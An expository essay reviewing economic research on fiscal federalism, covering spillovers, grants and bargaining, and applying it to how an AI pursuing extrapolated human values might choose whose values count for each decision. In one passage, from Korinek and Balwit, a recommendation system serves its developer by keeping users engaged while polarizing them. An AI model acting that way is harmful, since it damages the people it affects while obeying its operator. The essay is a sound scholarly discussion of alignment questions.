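In Banzhaf and Chupp's simulation, the first pollution cuts are cheap and the last ones are extremely expensive. At a price near $3,912, plants in most states have already made nearly all the cuts they can, so a moderate error in the price hardly changes what they do. The states' own prices are always too low, and they fall in a range where plants still respond strongly, so errors of the same size do more damage under state policies.

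Banzhaf and Chupp present this as a third factor in choosing between local and central decisions, alongside spillovers and local differences. The published version, *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2012), extends the point to the cost of providing public goods in general.

A better national total can still leave some states worse off. Eight western states, West Virginia and Alabama would do better if each state set its own price, because the uniform price makes them cut pollution too much. The other 35 would do better under the uniform price, since it also reduces the pollution that reaches them from upwind.

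For nitrogen oxides, another power plant pollutant, state policies lose 76.2 percent of the possible benefit and the uniform price loses 2.32 percent. The uniform price also did better when Banzhaf and Chupp assumed that people in richer states would pay more to avoid the same risk. That assumption makes the states differ more, which should favor local decisions, but it also makes the spillovers more important because poorer states tend to be upwind of richer ones.

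### How far the pollution result reaches

The uniform policy in this study is more flexible than the one in Oates's theorem. It sets one price for all states but lets them cut different amounts, so states where cuts are cheaper cut more. A rule that required the same cut everywhere could perform quite differently.

The study also compares a national government that sets its single price perfectly with states that ignore everyone outside their borders. Banzhaf and Chupp cite border-pollution studies that mostly support their assumption about the states, but they admit that the actual national government had acted nothing like the one they describe. In the years before they wrote, permits to emit a ton of sulfur dioxide sold for between $100 and $1,600, far below $3,912.

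Drinking water gives the opposite result, because treating one town's supply does little for the next. Banzhaf and Chupp cite Dinan, Cropper and Portney (1999), who found that a uniform national standard could cost some households up to $774 a year. Small water systems have fewer households to share the cost of treatment, so a standard that suits a city can cost a village more than it is worth.

### When states let counties ban liquor

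Banzhaf and Chupp calculated what each arrangement would achieve if governments used it as well as they could. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002), in *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, used American liquor laws to test whether governments actually leave decisions to local units when tastes differ. They describe it as the first formal test of the idea.

National prohibition ended in December 1933, and each state had to decide whether shops could sell spirits. Some states made one rule for the whole state. Others let counties, and sometimes towns, choose whether to allow sales ("wet") or ban them ("dry"). Localities held 5,140 elections on the question between 1934 and 1939.

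Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee model a state legislature in which each member represents one district and members can trade votes. A statewide rule suits the districts that agree with it and hurts the others. Members also benefit from keeping the decision at state level, for instance because liquor businesses then give money to them rather than to local politicians. If the minority would gain enough from local control to compensate all the members for losing this benefit, the legislature lets districts decide.

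Suppose a state has seven dry districts, which each gain 3 from a ban and lose 3 from legal sales, and three wet districts, which each gain 4 from legal sales and lose 4 from a ban. A statewide rule would be a ban, since the dry districts care more in total. Local choice would move each wet district from −4 to 4, a total gain of 24. If each of the ten members loses 2 by giving up control, they lose 20 in total, so the wet members can buy enough support for local choice. If the wet districts cared only as much as the dry ones, their total gain would be 18 and the ban would stay.

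To test this, Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee needed to know what people wanted in every county, including those that couldn't set their own liquor law. For the counties that could, they related the choice to residents' religion, income, education and other characteristics, using data from five years between 1935 and 1970. Counties with more Baptists and Methodists tended to be dry, and counties with more Catholics and Lutherans tended to be wet. They used these relationships to estimate preferences in all of the roughly 3,100 counties in the 48 contiguous states.

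Five states switched from a statewide rule to local choice during the period, which made it possible to check the estimates. The estimates correctly predicted 86.9 percent of the 510 county policies that followed. Guessing "dry" for every county would have been right about two thirds of the time.

States where tastes differed more were more likely to let local governments decide, as the theory predicts. This does not show that people in those states were better off. In the model, legislators give up control because they get something in return, and no one needs to have calculated total welfare.

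A county was also more likely to allow alcohol sales if its neighbors had the kinds of residents who favored them, perhaps because a dry county still had to deal with drunk drivers from wet ones nearby. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee adjusted their estimates for this. Their model leaves out people who morally object to drinking anywhere in the state, though they acknowledge that such people may oppose local choice.

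Arnold and Sieg (2023), in *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era*, come closer to measuring welfare. They estimate that Texas voters had very different attitudes to alcohol and that spillovers between places were significant, but their model still predicts notable gains from local choice. The two districts are in the same situation at a spillover of 0.1 or 0.2, where deciding separately loses some welfare but a uniform policy would lose more.

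### More than two levels of government

Comparing only local and national decisions leaves out the levels of government in between. Shani and Reingewertz cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which 72 percent of 135 countries had at least two levels of government below the national one. They add a regional level to the theory and allow people in the same town to want different amounts of a service.

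In their model, a resident gets a value *V* from each unit of the service up to the number she wants, and nothing from any further units. She pays *C* for every unit the government provides, whether she wants it or not. Each government provides the average of what its residents want, *Q*. The average net benefit per resident is then

*Q*(*V* − *C*) − ½*V* × MAD,

where MAD, the mean absolute deviation, is the average distance between what a resident wants and what the government provides.

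Larger units usually contain a wider range of tastes, which raises the MAD. If every level of government has the same costs, the lowest level does best, which gives Shani and Reingewertz another proof of Oates's theorem. But larger units may provide the service at a lower average cost. A higher level is better if these savings exceed the loss from the wider range of tastes.

Suppose a country has four towns of equal size whose residents want 2, 4, 8 and 10 units. The first two towns form one region, and the last two form another. Each unit is worth 10 to a resident who wants it.

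| Who provides | Units provided | Cost per unit | Average loss from poor fit | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 2, 4, 8 and 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Regions | 3 and 9 | 4 | 5 | 31 |
| National government | 6 | 3 | 15 | 27 |

The regions do best because they save enough on costs to make up for a slightly worse fit. The national government saves more, but not enough to make up for its much worse fit. If we had compared only the towns and the national government, we would have chosen the towns and missed the best arrangement.

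The exact ranking depends on the assumption that each government provides the average, which isn't always the best single level in Shani and Reingewertz's model. If a service is cheap compared with its value, giving some people more than they want reduces net benefit less than giving others too little. In this example, the national government would do better to provide 8 units, which would raise its average net benefit from 27 to 31. Higher levels would also raise the regions' average to 32. The regions would still come first, but the national government would now beat the towns, which stay at 30.

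Shani and Reingewertz also treat spillovers differently from Besley and Coate. In their model, a spillover occurs when residents use a better service in the next town, such as a school, while still paying taxes at home. The other town bears the cost of serving them.

Such a move can be worthwhile or wasteful. Suppose each unit of a service is worth 10 and costs 5. A resident wants 10 units, but her town provides only 2. If she uses a neighboring town's service of 10 units, she gains 80 and the other town pays 50. If her own town already provided 8 units, she would gain only 20, and the other town would still pay 50. A shared regional service would prevent the wasteful move, but it would give both towns the same level of service.

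From this, Shani and Reingewertz conclude that a higher level of government should take over when spillovers are large and towns want similar things. When towns want very different things, they find that local provision is better however large the spillovers are, a result they contrast with most earlier studies. It depends on people being able to choose a neighboring town's service when their own suits them poorly. The result would apply to schools and clinics, but not to the flood barrier, since people in the city can't choose how much of the river reaches them.

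## Tailored central provision, grants and bargaining as alternatives to matching boundaries

When a town's flood barrier protects a city downstream, one remedy is to create a larger unit that contains both places. Other remedies leave the boundary where it is. A national government could decide on each barrier separately or subsidize the town to build higher, or the city could pay the town directly. If any of these works well, the fact that spillovers reach different distances doesn't prove that the deciding units should have different boundaries.

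### A planner who can treat districts differently

Oates's theorem assumes that a national government treats every district alike. Besley and Coate objected that it need not. A planner who can build a different park in each district can suit local tastes and also account for the benefit to neighboring districts.

Breton objects in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure* that central provision is uniform in Oates's theory only by definition, because Oates counted tailored national provision as decentralization. National governments often vary their policies from place to place. Canada's federal government pursues different aims for fishing on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and France lets prefects, the officials it posts around the country, adapt national policies to local conditions. Where a national policy is uniform, citizens may want it that way, as they probably do with the right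 to a passport.

The earlier two-park example shows how much tailoring could achieve. Income and price are again 1, and κ is the spillover. Residents put an average weight on parks of 0.2 in district 1 and 0.4 in district 2.

Suppose a planner chooses both parks and also decides how much to charge each district. With logarithmic utility, total welfare is highest when the planner divides the two districts' income in proportion to the weights that residents put on each use of it. The best parks are therefore

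*g*₁ = *m*₁(1 − κ) + *m*₂κ and *g*₂ = *m*₂(1 − κ) + *m*₁κ,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average weights. At κ = 0.2, this gives parks of 0.24 and 0.36. District 1 pays 0.2 and district 2 pays 0.4, whatever the spillover.

The planner might instead have to charge everyone the same tax, as most national governments roughly do. The best park sizes do not change, but each district now pays 0.3. The table compares total welfare under both kinds of tailoring with the earlier results. Figures closer to zero are better.

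| Arrangement | κ = 0 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local choice | −1.173 | −1.213 | −1.342 |
| Same park and same tax everywhere | −1.222 | −1.222 | −1.222 |
| Tailored parks, same tax | −1.188 | −1.210 | −1.222 |
| Tailored parks, tailored charges | −1.173 | −1.195 | −1.207 |

A planner who can tailor both parks and charges to each district never does worse than local choice, because she can copy what the districts would have done. She does equally well when there is no spillover and better when there is any.

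A planner who tailors the parks but splits their cost equally does worse than local choice at κ = 0, even though she builds the same parks. District 1 pays 0.3 for a park that costs 0.2, while district 2 pays 0.3 for one that costs 0.4. This planner overtakes local choice only at a spillover of about 0.18, not much below the 0.23 at which uniform provision does. Most of the advantage of tailoring therefore depends on tailoring what each district pays.

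Olson's principle has the same implication, since it covers who pays as well as who decides. The planner's charges are Lindahl prices. At κ = 0.2, district 2 pays 0.4, of which 0.32 is for its own park and 0.08 is for district 1's. District 1 pays 0.16 for its own park and 0.04 for district 2's.

### How legislatures misuse the freedom to tailor

If a planner could do all this, there would be no reason to let local governments choose anything. Besley and Coate conclude that the case for local choice must rest on how national decisions are actually made, so they replace the planner with a legislature made up of one elected representative from each district.

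In one version, a randomly chosen representative sets both parks to suit his own district while everyone pays the same tax. This represents a legislature in which a bare majority takes what it can. With no spillover, the other district gets no park. Suppose κ is 0.2 and the typical voter in each district has the average taste for parks. Total welfare then averages −1.405, far worse than under either local choice or identical parks. Larger spillovers reduce the damage because the winning district also wants a decent park next door. In this example, the legislature does better than local choice once the spillover exceeds about 0.4.

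In the other version, the representatives cooperate to maximize their joint utility, but voters take advantage of this. Suppose the average weight on parks is 0.3 in both districts and there is no spillover. On its own, each district would build a park of 0.3. In the legislature, each district pays only half the cost of its own park, so its voters gain by electing someone who is keener on parks than they are. Both districts elect representatives with a weight of about 0.46, and both parks grow to 0.46. Total welfare falls from −1.222 to −1.331. Besley and Coate therefore find that local choice can do better even when the districts are identical, which never happens in Oates's version.

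The legislature can also be biased toward providing too little. *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition* (Janeba and Wilson, 2010) cites work by Dur and Roelfsema on projects whose costs the districts can't fully share. In that case, voters elect representatives who want less provision than the voters themselves do.

A well-meaning planner does better with a separate tax for each district, but a legislative coalition with the same power could take the losing district's entire income. Besley and Coate suspect that federations have common tax codes largely because such codes limit this kind of redistribution.

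Lockwood (2002), in *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization*, models regional delegates who vote on packages of local projects. The delegates choose inefficiently because their choices depend too little on how much each project benefits its own region. Contrary to Oates's simple trade-off, weaker spillovers and larger differences between regions need not increase the gain from decentralizing in his model. In an earlier version, *Distributive Politics and the Benefits of Decentralisation* (1998), Lockwood found that the strength of the spillovers determines how evenly a legislature spreads projects among regions, so uniformity results from politics and need not be assumed at the start.

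Even without bargaining among regions, a national government may have less reason to please each one. Seabright (1996), in *Accountability and decentralisation in government*, argues that centralization makes it easier to coordinate policies but harder to hold a government to account. The townspeople can vote out a mayor who neglects their barrier, but not a national government that the rest of the country likes.

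### What the planner would have to know

These reasons are all political and would disappear if one impartial decision-maker, such as a trusted official or perhaps an AI, replaced the legislature. A second kind of reason would remain, because that decision-maker might still lack the knowledge of local tastes and costs that Oates thought local governments have.

Asking the districts doesn't necessarily solve this. In the example with tailored charges, each district's charge equals the weight it puts on parks, so district 1 pays 0.2 if it answers truthfully. Suppose κ is 0.2 and district 1 claims a weight of 0.1. The planner then charges it 0.1 and builds parks of 0.16 and 0.34 instead of 0.24 and 0.36. District 1 loses a third of its own park but is still better off, because it saves 0.1 and still enjoys much of what district 2 pays for. District 2 loses nearly twice as much as district 1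 gains. Without spillovers, district 1 would pay only for its own park and have no reason to lie.

Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, explains how this problem could lead to uniform provision. A region has reason to misreport if it expects the national government to use its answers against it. This is especially true of a region with little interest in the service, which would otherwise end up paying for everyone else's. Because the government can't get honest answers, it provides the same level of service to every region.

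It is less clear how much more local governments know. Breton asks how they are supposed to get better information and why they would act on it. He also doubts that smaller places have more uniform tastes, and points out that the city of Toronto has more than 120 ethnic groups while Prince Edward Island is an entire province. Janeba and Wilson agree that economists don't understand very well where the local information advantage comes from.

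### Subsidizing the town to build higher

A national government that can't run every town's affairs can still change the prices towns face. With a matching grant, it adds a fixed amount to every dollar a local government spends on a given service. The town still decides how high to build its barrier but pays less for each meter.

The barrier in the earlier example costs 25 per meter, and the town builds it to two meters although three would be best. The third meter is worth 20 to each community, so half of its benefit goes to the city and the grant should cover half of the cost. The town then pays 12.5 per meter, so it builds the third meter, which is worth 20 to it, but not the fourth, which is worth only 10.

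Agrawal and co-authors, in work that their review summarizes, call the right subsidy per dollar of total spending the marginal corrective transfer, or MCT. The matching rate on each dollar of the local government's own money is

MCT / (1 − MCT).

For the barrier, the MCT is 0.5 and the rate is 1, so the government adds a dollar to each dollar the town spends. If outsiders received 80 percent of the benefit, the government would have to add four dollars. The MCT is negative for the embankments, which cost the town 100 and do 50 of damage in the city. The government would have to charge the town 50 cents for each dollar it spends, raising the cost to 150. The town would then drop the plan, because the embankments are worth only 120 to it.

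As the MCT approaches 1, the rate grows without limit. If nearly all the benefit goes to outsiders, the town has almost no reason to spend its own money, and the national government may as well provide the service itself. Agrawal and colleagues report that the optimal rate is infinite in some cases. They compared six policy areas in the United States and found that school education warranted the largest subsidy, while the subsidies and tax credits that states use to lure firms from one another warranted the largest charge.

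For the two parks at κ = 0.2, the right rates are 50 cents per dollar for district 1 and 12.5 cents for district 2. District 1 needs the larger subsidy because its neighbors care more about parks than its own residents do, and so receive a larger share of the benefit. With these rates, and a fixed tax of 0.04 on district 1 and 0.08 on district 2 to pay for the grants, the districts choose parks of exactly 0.24 and 0.36. The planner achieved the same result with tailored charges, and setting the grant rates requires the same knowledge of what each park is worth to people on both sides of the border. It also matters who pays for the grants, because if the national government financed the subsidy for the barrier from general taxes, people who live nowhere near the river would pay for the city's protection.

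Some evidence suggests that matching grants change what governments spend. When Canada capped its matching grants to some provinces, those provinces cut the spending that the grants matched, relative to provinces without a cap. But local governments can relabel other spending to qualify for a grant. Agrawal and colleagues know of no empirical study that measures whether matching grants make people better off overall.

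### When the city pays the town

The city and the town could also reach an agreement without a larger government. If the barrier costs 100 and is worth 60 to the town and 50 to the city, any payment from the city between 40 and 50 leaves both at least as well off as without the barrier. Ronald Coase argued more generally in 1960 that voluntary agreements can deal with harms and benefits to outsiders.

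An agreement also has to satisfy both sides, which the planner's solution may not. In the example with two parks and κ = 0.2, the planner's charges of 0.2 and 0.4 raise total welfare, but district 2 does slightly worse than under local choice and would refuse them. If each side knows what the parks are worth to the other, they could instead agree that district 1 pays 0.22 and district 2 pays 0.38 for the same parks. Both would then do better than under local choice, and total welfare would be −1.196, only slightly below the planner's −1.195.

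Bargaining can fail when localities have private information and are free to refuse any deal. Morduch and Klibanoff (1995), in *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency*, find that under these conditions it can reach the efficient outcome only when spillovers are relatively large. In some cases it can't improve matters at all, even though everyone knows that an agreement could produce gains.

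A made-up example shows why larger spillovers make agreement easier. Suppose the town is considering a new flood wall. After its cost, the wall could leave the town anywhere from $10 million better off to $10 million worse off, with every amount equally likely. The town knows the true figure and the city doesn't. Without any payment, the town builds the wall half the time.

If the wall is worth $8 million to the city, the city might offer $4 million for it. This would raise the chance of a wall from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth $1.6 million to the city on average. But the city would also pay when the town would have built the wall anyway, so it would pay $4 million 70 percent of the time, or $2.8 million on average. Any other offer would also lose the city money, so it offers nothing. If the town's loss is $3 million, the two communities miss a combined gain of $5 million.

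If the wall is worth $15 million to the city, the town should always build it, since the town can't lose more than $10 million. But the city can offer at most $5 million before it would do better, on average, to offer nothing, and with that offer the town builds the wall 75 percent of the time. The city can justify offering $10 million, which the town will always accept, only if the wall is worth at least $20 million to the city. The gain is then large enough to cover the money wasted when the town would have built the wall anyway.

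An earlier version of the work, *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency* (1994), adds that where improvement is possible, simple taxes or subsidies can achieve the best result that the private information allows. The usual Pigouvian tax, which charges a polluter for the harm it does to others, cannot be used in this setting.

Breton emphasizes more ordinary obstacles. Officials quarrel, trust comes and goes, and governments try to leave the work to others. A country can hardly reassign powers every time this happens, so he expects some spillovers to go uncorrected at any given time.

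France now requires every town to belong to a joint body that provides services such as water and waste collection, although towns can choose their partners. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study by Tricaud (2021) of the towns that joined only because the law required it. In the cities, these towns saw more construction, which suggests that they had been blocking housing that the wider area needed. In the countryside, they lost services such as libraries to larger neighbors. Tricaud found neither effect in towns that had joined voluntarily. The holdouts apparently had something to lose, and their partners would have had to give something up to compensate them. Another study found that the joint bodies raised the average local tax bill by 35 percent, so sharing services did not necessarily save residents money.

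### When local choice needs no correction

In a few models, communities deal with spillovers efficiently even though each cares only about its own residents. Wellisch (1993) built on a model by Myers in which identical people can move freely between two communities. Each community has reason to send money to the other to prevent an unwanted influx of people. In Wellisch's version, these voluntary transfers also lead both communities to provide the efficient amount of public goods, even with spillovers.

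Free movement helps because it makes everyone share the consequences. If the town's low barrier left the city badly flooded, people would leave the city and crowd into the town until life was no better in one place than in the other. The townspeople would then suffer from the city's floods too and have a selfish reason to build a higher barrier.

Ogawa and Wildasin (2009) found a similar result for pollution from mobile capital, such as factories. Communities that compete for factories have a reason to keep their taxes low, but if some pollution stays where the factory is, a community also gains by raising its tax and driving the factory away. In their model, the two incentives exactly offset each other, and no national intervention is necessary.

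Agrawal and colleagues regard both results as unusual exceptions to the rule that spillovers cause inefficiency. Wellisch's result holds only if people are identical and can move freely, but most people in a flooded city have jobs, relatives and houses that keep them there.

### When a larger spillover favors local choice

In the two-park example, a larger spillover always reduces the advantage of local choice. Koethenbuerger shows that a larger spillover can increase that advantage in a model where a resident enjoys all of her own district's park plus a share α of the neighboring one. In that model, a larger spillover adds to the total benefit, whereas κ in the two-park example only divides a fixed amount of interest between the parks.

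Suppose a resident's utility is her private spending plus 2θ√*G*, where *G* is the amount of park she enjoys and θ is how much she cares about parks. Let θ be 2 in one district and 7 in the other. With no spillover, the districts choose parks of 4 and 49 units, or 53 in total. The best uniform policy gives each district 20.25 units, or 40.5 in total. Total welfare is 12.5 higher under local choice. If the spillover α rises to 0.08, the difference grows to 13.2.

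The lead grows because local choice produces more park in total, so more spills over. The keen district builds a very large park, and even a small share of it is valuable to the neighbouring district. This happens only if extra units of park lose their value slowly enough and the spillover is small. It can't happen with the logarithmic utility that many economists use, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

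Koethenbuerger also proves that, in this model, a larger spillover can increase the advantage of local choice only where local choice is already better. Once the spillover is large enough to make uniform provision better, any further increase favors uniform provision. The general rule still holds, but the size of a spillover alone doesn't show how much a country would lose by centralizing.

### When people can move

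Most of these comparisons assume that people don't move. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2011), in *Oates' Decentralization Theorem with Household Mobility*, let some residents of two identical districts move, at a cost that differs from person to person. Because moving costs differ, the efficient outcome that Wellisch found no longer follows.

They find that greater mobility favors central decisions. Under local choice, each district worries that higher taxes will drive people away, so taxes and public services fall further below the efficient level as more people become able to move. This doesn't happen without spillovers, or when both districts benefit equally from each other's services. When spillovers are partial, a person who leaves a high-tax district can still enjoy some of what it provides.

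Under central choice, their national government behaves like Besley and Coate's selfish majority. One district controls the budget and puts all the public services in its own area. Mobility helps because people can leave the neglected district for the favored one. In one of their examples, when nobody can move, local choice is better for any spillover below one half. As more people become able to move, central choice becomes better than local choice at smaller spillovers.

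The second part of this argument is less reassuring than the first because Bloch and Zenginobuz measure welfare by residents' average utility after moving, without subtracting the cost of moving. Part of central government's apparent advantage comes from residents being able to escape its unfair treatment by moving, at their own expense. If a planner built good services in both districts, they would have no reason to leave.

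Countries have not followed the policy the model implies. Bloch and Zenginobuz cite an index of decentralization that rose from an average of 1.03 in 1975 to 1.94 in 1995 across 48 large countries, and they also report that migration within Europe increased in the following decade. They attribute the trend toward local government to politics rather than to careful calculation of which level should provide each service.

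## A rule that sizes the extrapolation base by spillovers

An AI with accurate models of everyone's values could tailor its decisions to each district, as the ideal planner did with the parks. Oates's reason for having small groups decide would then not apply. A rule that draws a new extrapolation base for each choice, from the people that choice affects, therefore needs another justification.

Nobody seems to have published this rule in full, but several writers have proposed parts of it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation system that keeps people engaged on a social network but makes them more politically polarized. The system is directly aligned because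 it does what the developer wanted, but socially misaligned because it harms everyone else. Korinek and Balwit, like LaCroix, work with people's preferences and social norms as they are, and do not ask what people would want after reflection.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it, meaning how much the choice between the options affects her interests. Sizing the extrapolation base by spillovers would apply a similar idea, which they proposed for democracies, to Yudkowsky's idealized people.

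### The rule step by step

To decide on the flood barrier, the AI would:

1. Fix the choice and list the options, such as a low barrier and a high one.
2. Predict how well or badly each option would leave each person.
3. Admit everyone whose stake exceeds a threshold, or else admit everyone and weight each person by stake.
4. Idealize the values of the people it has admitted.
5. Combine these values into a ranking of the options.
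6. Carry out the option at the top.

The list of options affects whom the AI includes in the extrapolation base. The farmer's field will flood behind a barrier of either height, so he has no stake in the choice between low and high, and the AI would leave him out. If building nothing is also an option, he has a great deal at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that one must measure stakes separately for each pair of options, and admit this would be tedious in practice.

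The AI also can't carry out the steps strictly in this order. Suppose a new street lamp will shine into a man's bedroom. He says he doesn't mind, but he would if he knew what the light will do to his sleep. Whether he has a stake depends on what he would want with more knowledge, so the AI must idealize his values before it can decide whether to include him in the base. It would have to model many more people than it ended up counting, so a smaller base would not save it much work.

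### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule rests on four premises:

- The people who bear the effects of a choice should be the ones who decide it.
- Smaller groups differ less within themselves, so their idealized values agree on more.
- An AI can tell whom a choice affects.
- Counting people whom a choice does not affect makes the decision worse.

If all four premises are true, the AI should consult the people a choice affects and nobody else. Whether an AI could trace effects well enough is mostly a measurement problem. The other premises raise difficulties even if it could trace every effect.

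### Having a stake and having a say

Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer two moral reasons for giving more power to people with more at stake. The first is respect. If a whole country votes on a town's park, everyone has an equal say, but the townspeople must obey strangers who will never use it. Letting each town decide on its own park still treats everyone equally, and shows each person more respect. The second is autonomy, or control over one's own life. Some choices, such as what to believe, affect only one person, and she should make them alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think many human rights protect such choices, so rights and democracy follow from the same principle.

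They also point out that no election has ever given everyone equal power, because the people inside a border get one vote each and the people outside get none. Their principle supports local government for local matters, but it also leads them to favor some kind of world government, because many decisions now have effects everywhere.

In political theory, the all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Theorists disagree about how to weight the votes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights are open to serious objections, and they defend their own method, the Independent Proportionality Criterion.

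Sometimes people have a large stake in a decision but no good claim to a say in it. Suppose a novelist wants to end a popular series. A million readers would each lose something worth $20 to them, and the $20 million total is probably more than stopping is worth to her. Most people would still think the decision is hers. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar case with two companies that compete fiercely. If one company's AI system improves its product, the other's workers and shareholders may lose a great deal. Most societies allow this without the rival's permission, as long as the competition is lawful and benefits consumers. An AI that used a spillover-sized base would need to know about such exceptions, and it couldn't learn them from the size of the effects.

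In other cases, people with no stake of their own ought to have a say. Adults expect a six-month-old baby to grow into an ordinary human being, but her own mind may not contain that expectation. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that extrapolated only her values might turn her into something quite different. He wanted the rest of humanity to count as well, partly so that other people could decide what it means to help a baby.

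The baby's parents would usually be in a spillover-sized base too, but an orphan would have no such protection. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the share of someone who can't judge her own interests to whoever would represent those interests best. For children's long-term political interests, they suggest the whole electorate. An AI that followed their advice would sometimes have to consult many people the choice doesn't affect.

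### Whether small groups agree more

Korinek and Balwit support the premise that smaller groups agree on more. They think an AI system should respect the rankings on which a group broadly agrees, which usually cover only some of the options. For example, people might agree that A is better than both B and C, but not on whether B is better than C. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to share fewer such rankings, much as LaCroix expects them to share fewer values.

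This depends on how much agreement the AI requires. Suppose each person has a 99 percent chance of preferring A to B, independently of everyone else. Ten people will then all prefer A about 90 percent of the time, 200 people about 13 percent of the time, and 10,000 people practically never. But Korinek and Balwit also allow for near-universal agreement. If 95 percent is enough, 200 people will almost certainly meet the standard, while ten people still have to be unanimous. Larger groups have trouble meeting a standard like this mainly because they include people with different lives and beliefs.

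The people a choice affects may also have very different lives and beliefs. Korinek and Balwit's examples of small groups are clubs, universities, companies and cities, whose members often have something in common. The people the barrier would affect have only the river in common, and it would help some and harm others. A base sized by spillovers can therefore contain sharper disagreement than a random group of the same size, most of whom wouldn't care about the river.

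### Two hundred residents and ten thousand outsiders

The premise that counting unaffected people does harm is the most important of the four, because without it the AI could count everyone. Suppose a neighborhood of 200 residents must choose between two park designs, and 140 prefer design A while 60 prefer design B. Another 10,000 people live too far away to use the park and hardly care, but 51 percent of them lean slightly toward B.

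If everyone has one vote, B wins by 5,160 to 5,040. The outsiders have overruled the residents on a matter that barely concerns them.

Now suppose the AI also counts how much each person cares. Getting the preferred design is worth $100 to each resident and 10 cents to each outsider. Residents who favor A outnumber those who favor B by 80, so A leads by $8,000. Outsiders who lean toward B outnumber those who lean toward A by 200, which reduces A's lead by only $20.

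| How the AI counts | Residents only | Residents and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | A wins, 140 to 60 | B wins, 5,160 to 5,040 |
| By strength of preference | A wins by $8,000 | A wins by $7,980 |

Once we weight preferences by strength, the outsiders make almost no difference. They could change the result only if the choice were worth more than $40 to each of them. Indifferent people add zero, however many there are, so excluding them has no benefit.

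"Almost indifferent" has to mean something stricter when the base is all of humanity. If 51 percent of eight billion people leaned toward B, they would outweigh the residents as long as getting B was worth more than a two-hundredth of a cent to each of them. That would be the right result if only total benefit mattered, but an AI probably couldn't tell a preference that small from an error in its own estimate.

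In a real referendum, many of the outsiders would not vote. If only a tenth of them did, still with 51 percent for B, A would win by 630 to 570. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that when people with little at stake abstain, an equal vote can give much the same result as a vote weighted by stake. An AI that counted modelled values would include the people who would have abstained, so it would lose this benefit unless it measured how strong those values were.

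Weighting preferences by strength also requires the AI to compare how much different people care, which is difficult. If it couldn't, and instead gave each person's preferences the same total weight, an outsider who cared about little besides this issue might count as much as a resident. The size of the base would then matter almost as much as it does in an equal vote.

### How CEV would handle the park

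In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggested rules for how much agreement an AI needs before it acts. The AI would consider how many people agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their reasons are. It would give an objection less weight if the objector's own wishes conflict, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one specific outcome.

Under these rules, the outsiders would have little influence on the choice between A and B. But the AI still might not build A, because 60 of the 200 residents object and a particular park design is a specific outcome. Even if the base included only the residents, the AI would probably leave the choice to them or their council. Yudkowsky also hoped that idealized humanity would set a few general rules for the world without managing the details of people's lives, so it might never consider the park.

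Later in the essay he had second thoughts about building these rules into the initial dynamic, his name for the first procedure the AI runs. If every change required a compromise, people might find it too hard to replace that procedure with a better one.

A smaller base can help when local people agree with each other but the wider public is divided. Suppose 190 of the 200 residents want the park to stay open until midnight, while the 10,000 outsiders split evenly. Then 95 percent of residents favor the later hours, but only 51 percent of residents and outsiders combined do. An AI that counted people equally and waited for broad agreement would extend the hours if it consulted only the residents, but not if it consulted everyone.

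Most of this advantage also disappears if strength of preference counts. With the same values of $100 and 10 cents, about 93 percent of the larger group's total strength of preference favors the later hours. A smaller base would still matter if CEV required most living humans to actively want something, which is one way to read Arbital's definition. No purely local wish could meet that standard. Nearly everyone in the world is indifferent to this park's opening hours, for example.

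The residents have to share the park, unlike pizza toppings. A helper can still act without full agreement. In Arbital's example, if no juice suits both people, the helper can flip a coin to decide whose preference to follow. A base sized by spillovers would identify the people who have to share, but the AI would still need a way to settle their disagreements.

Arbital also refers to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, a method for making decisions when ethical theories disagree. Each theory has a limited amount of influence, and more of it can go to the decisions that matter most under that theory. If people's influence worked the same way, the residents would use some of theirs on the park and the outsiders would save theirs for other things. A universal base would then give much the same results as a local one, and no one would have to draw a boundary around the residents.

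Whether this works well depends on what happens if the participants can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a random participant then becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to people who want to harm others. Suppose 1 percent of people would, as dictator, create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99 percent might give up nearly everything to avoid a 1 percent chance of it. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback. A spillover-sized base would keep such people out of local decisions that don't affect them, but not out of decisions that affect the whole world.

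### Admitting people or weighting them

An AI could avoid the question of whom to admit by weighting everyone according to stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a simple theorem about this. Let *I*ᵢ(A) measure how well option A serves person *i*'s interests, and let *f* be a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. Her stake in the choice between A and B is the size of

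*s*ᵢ = *f*(*I*ᵢ(A)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(B)).

If *s*ᵢ is positive, she votes for A, and if it is negative, she votes for B. Her vote has a weight equal to the size of *s*ᵢ. Option A wins if the votes for it have more total weight than the votes against it, which happens when

Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(A)) > Σ *f*(*I*ᵢ(B)).

Weighted voting therefore always picks the option with the larger total benefit, as long as people vote according to their interests. It also prevents the cycles that can occur under ordinary majority voting, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

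If votes are weighted perfectly by stake, a person with no stake has a vote of weight zero. An AI could then use a base of all living humans for every decision and get the same results as with a base of only the people that decision affects.

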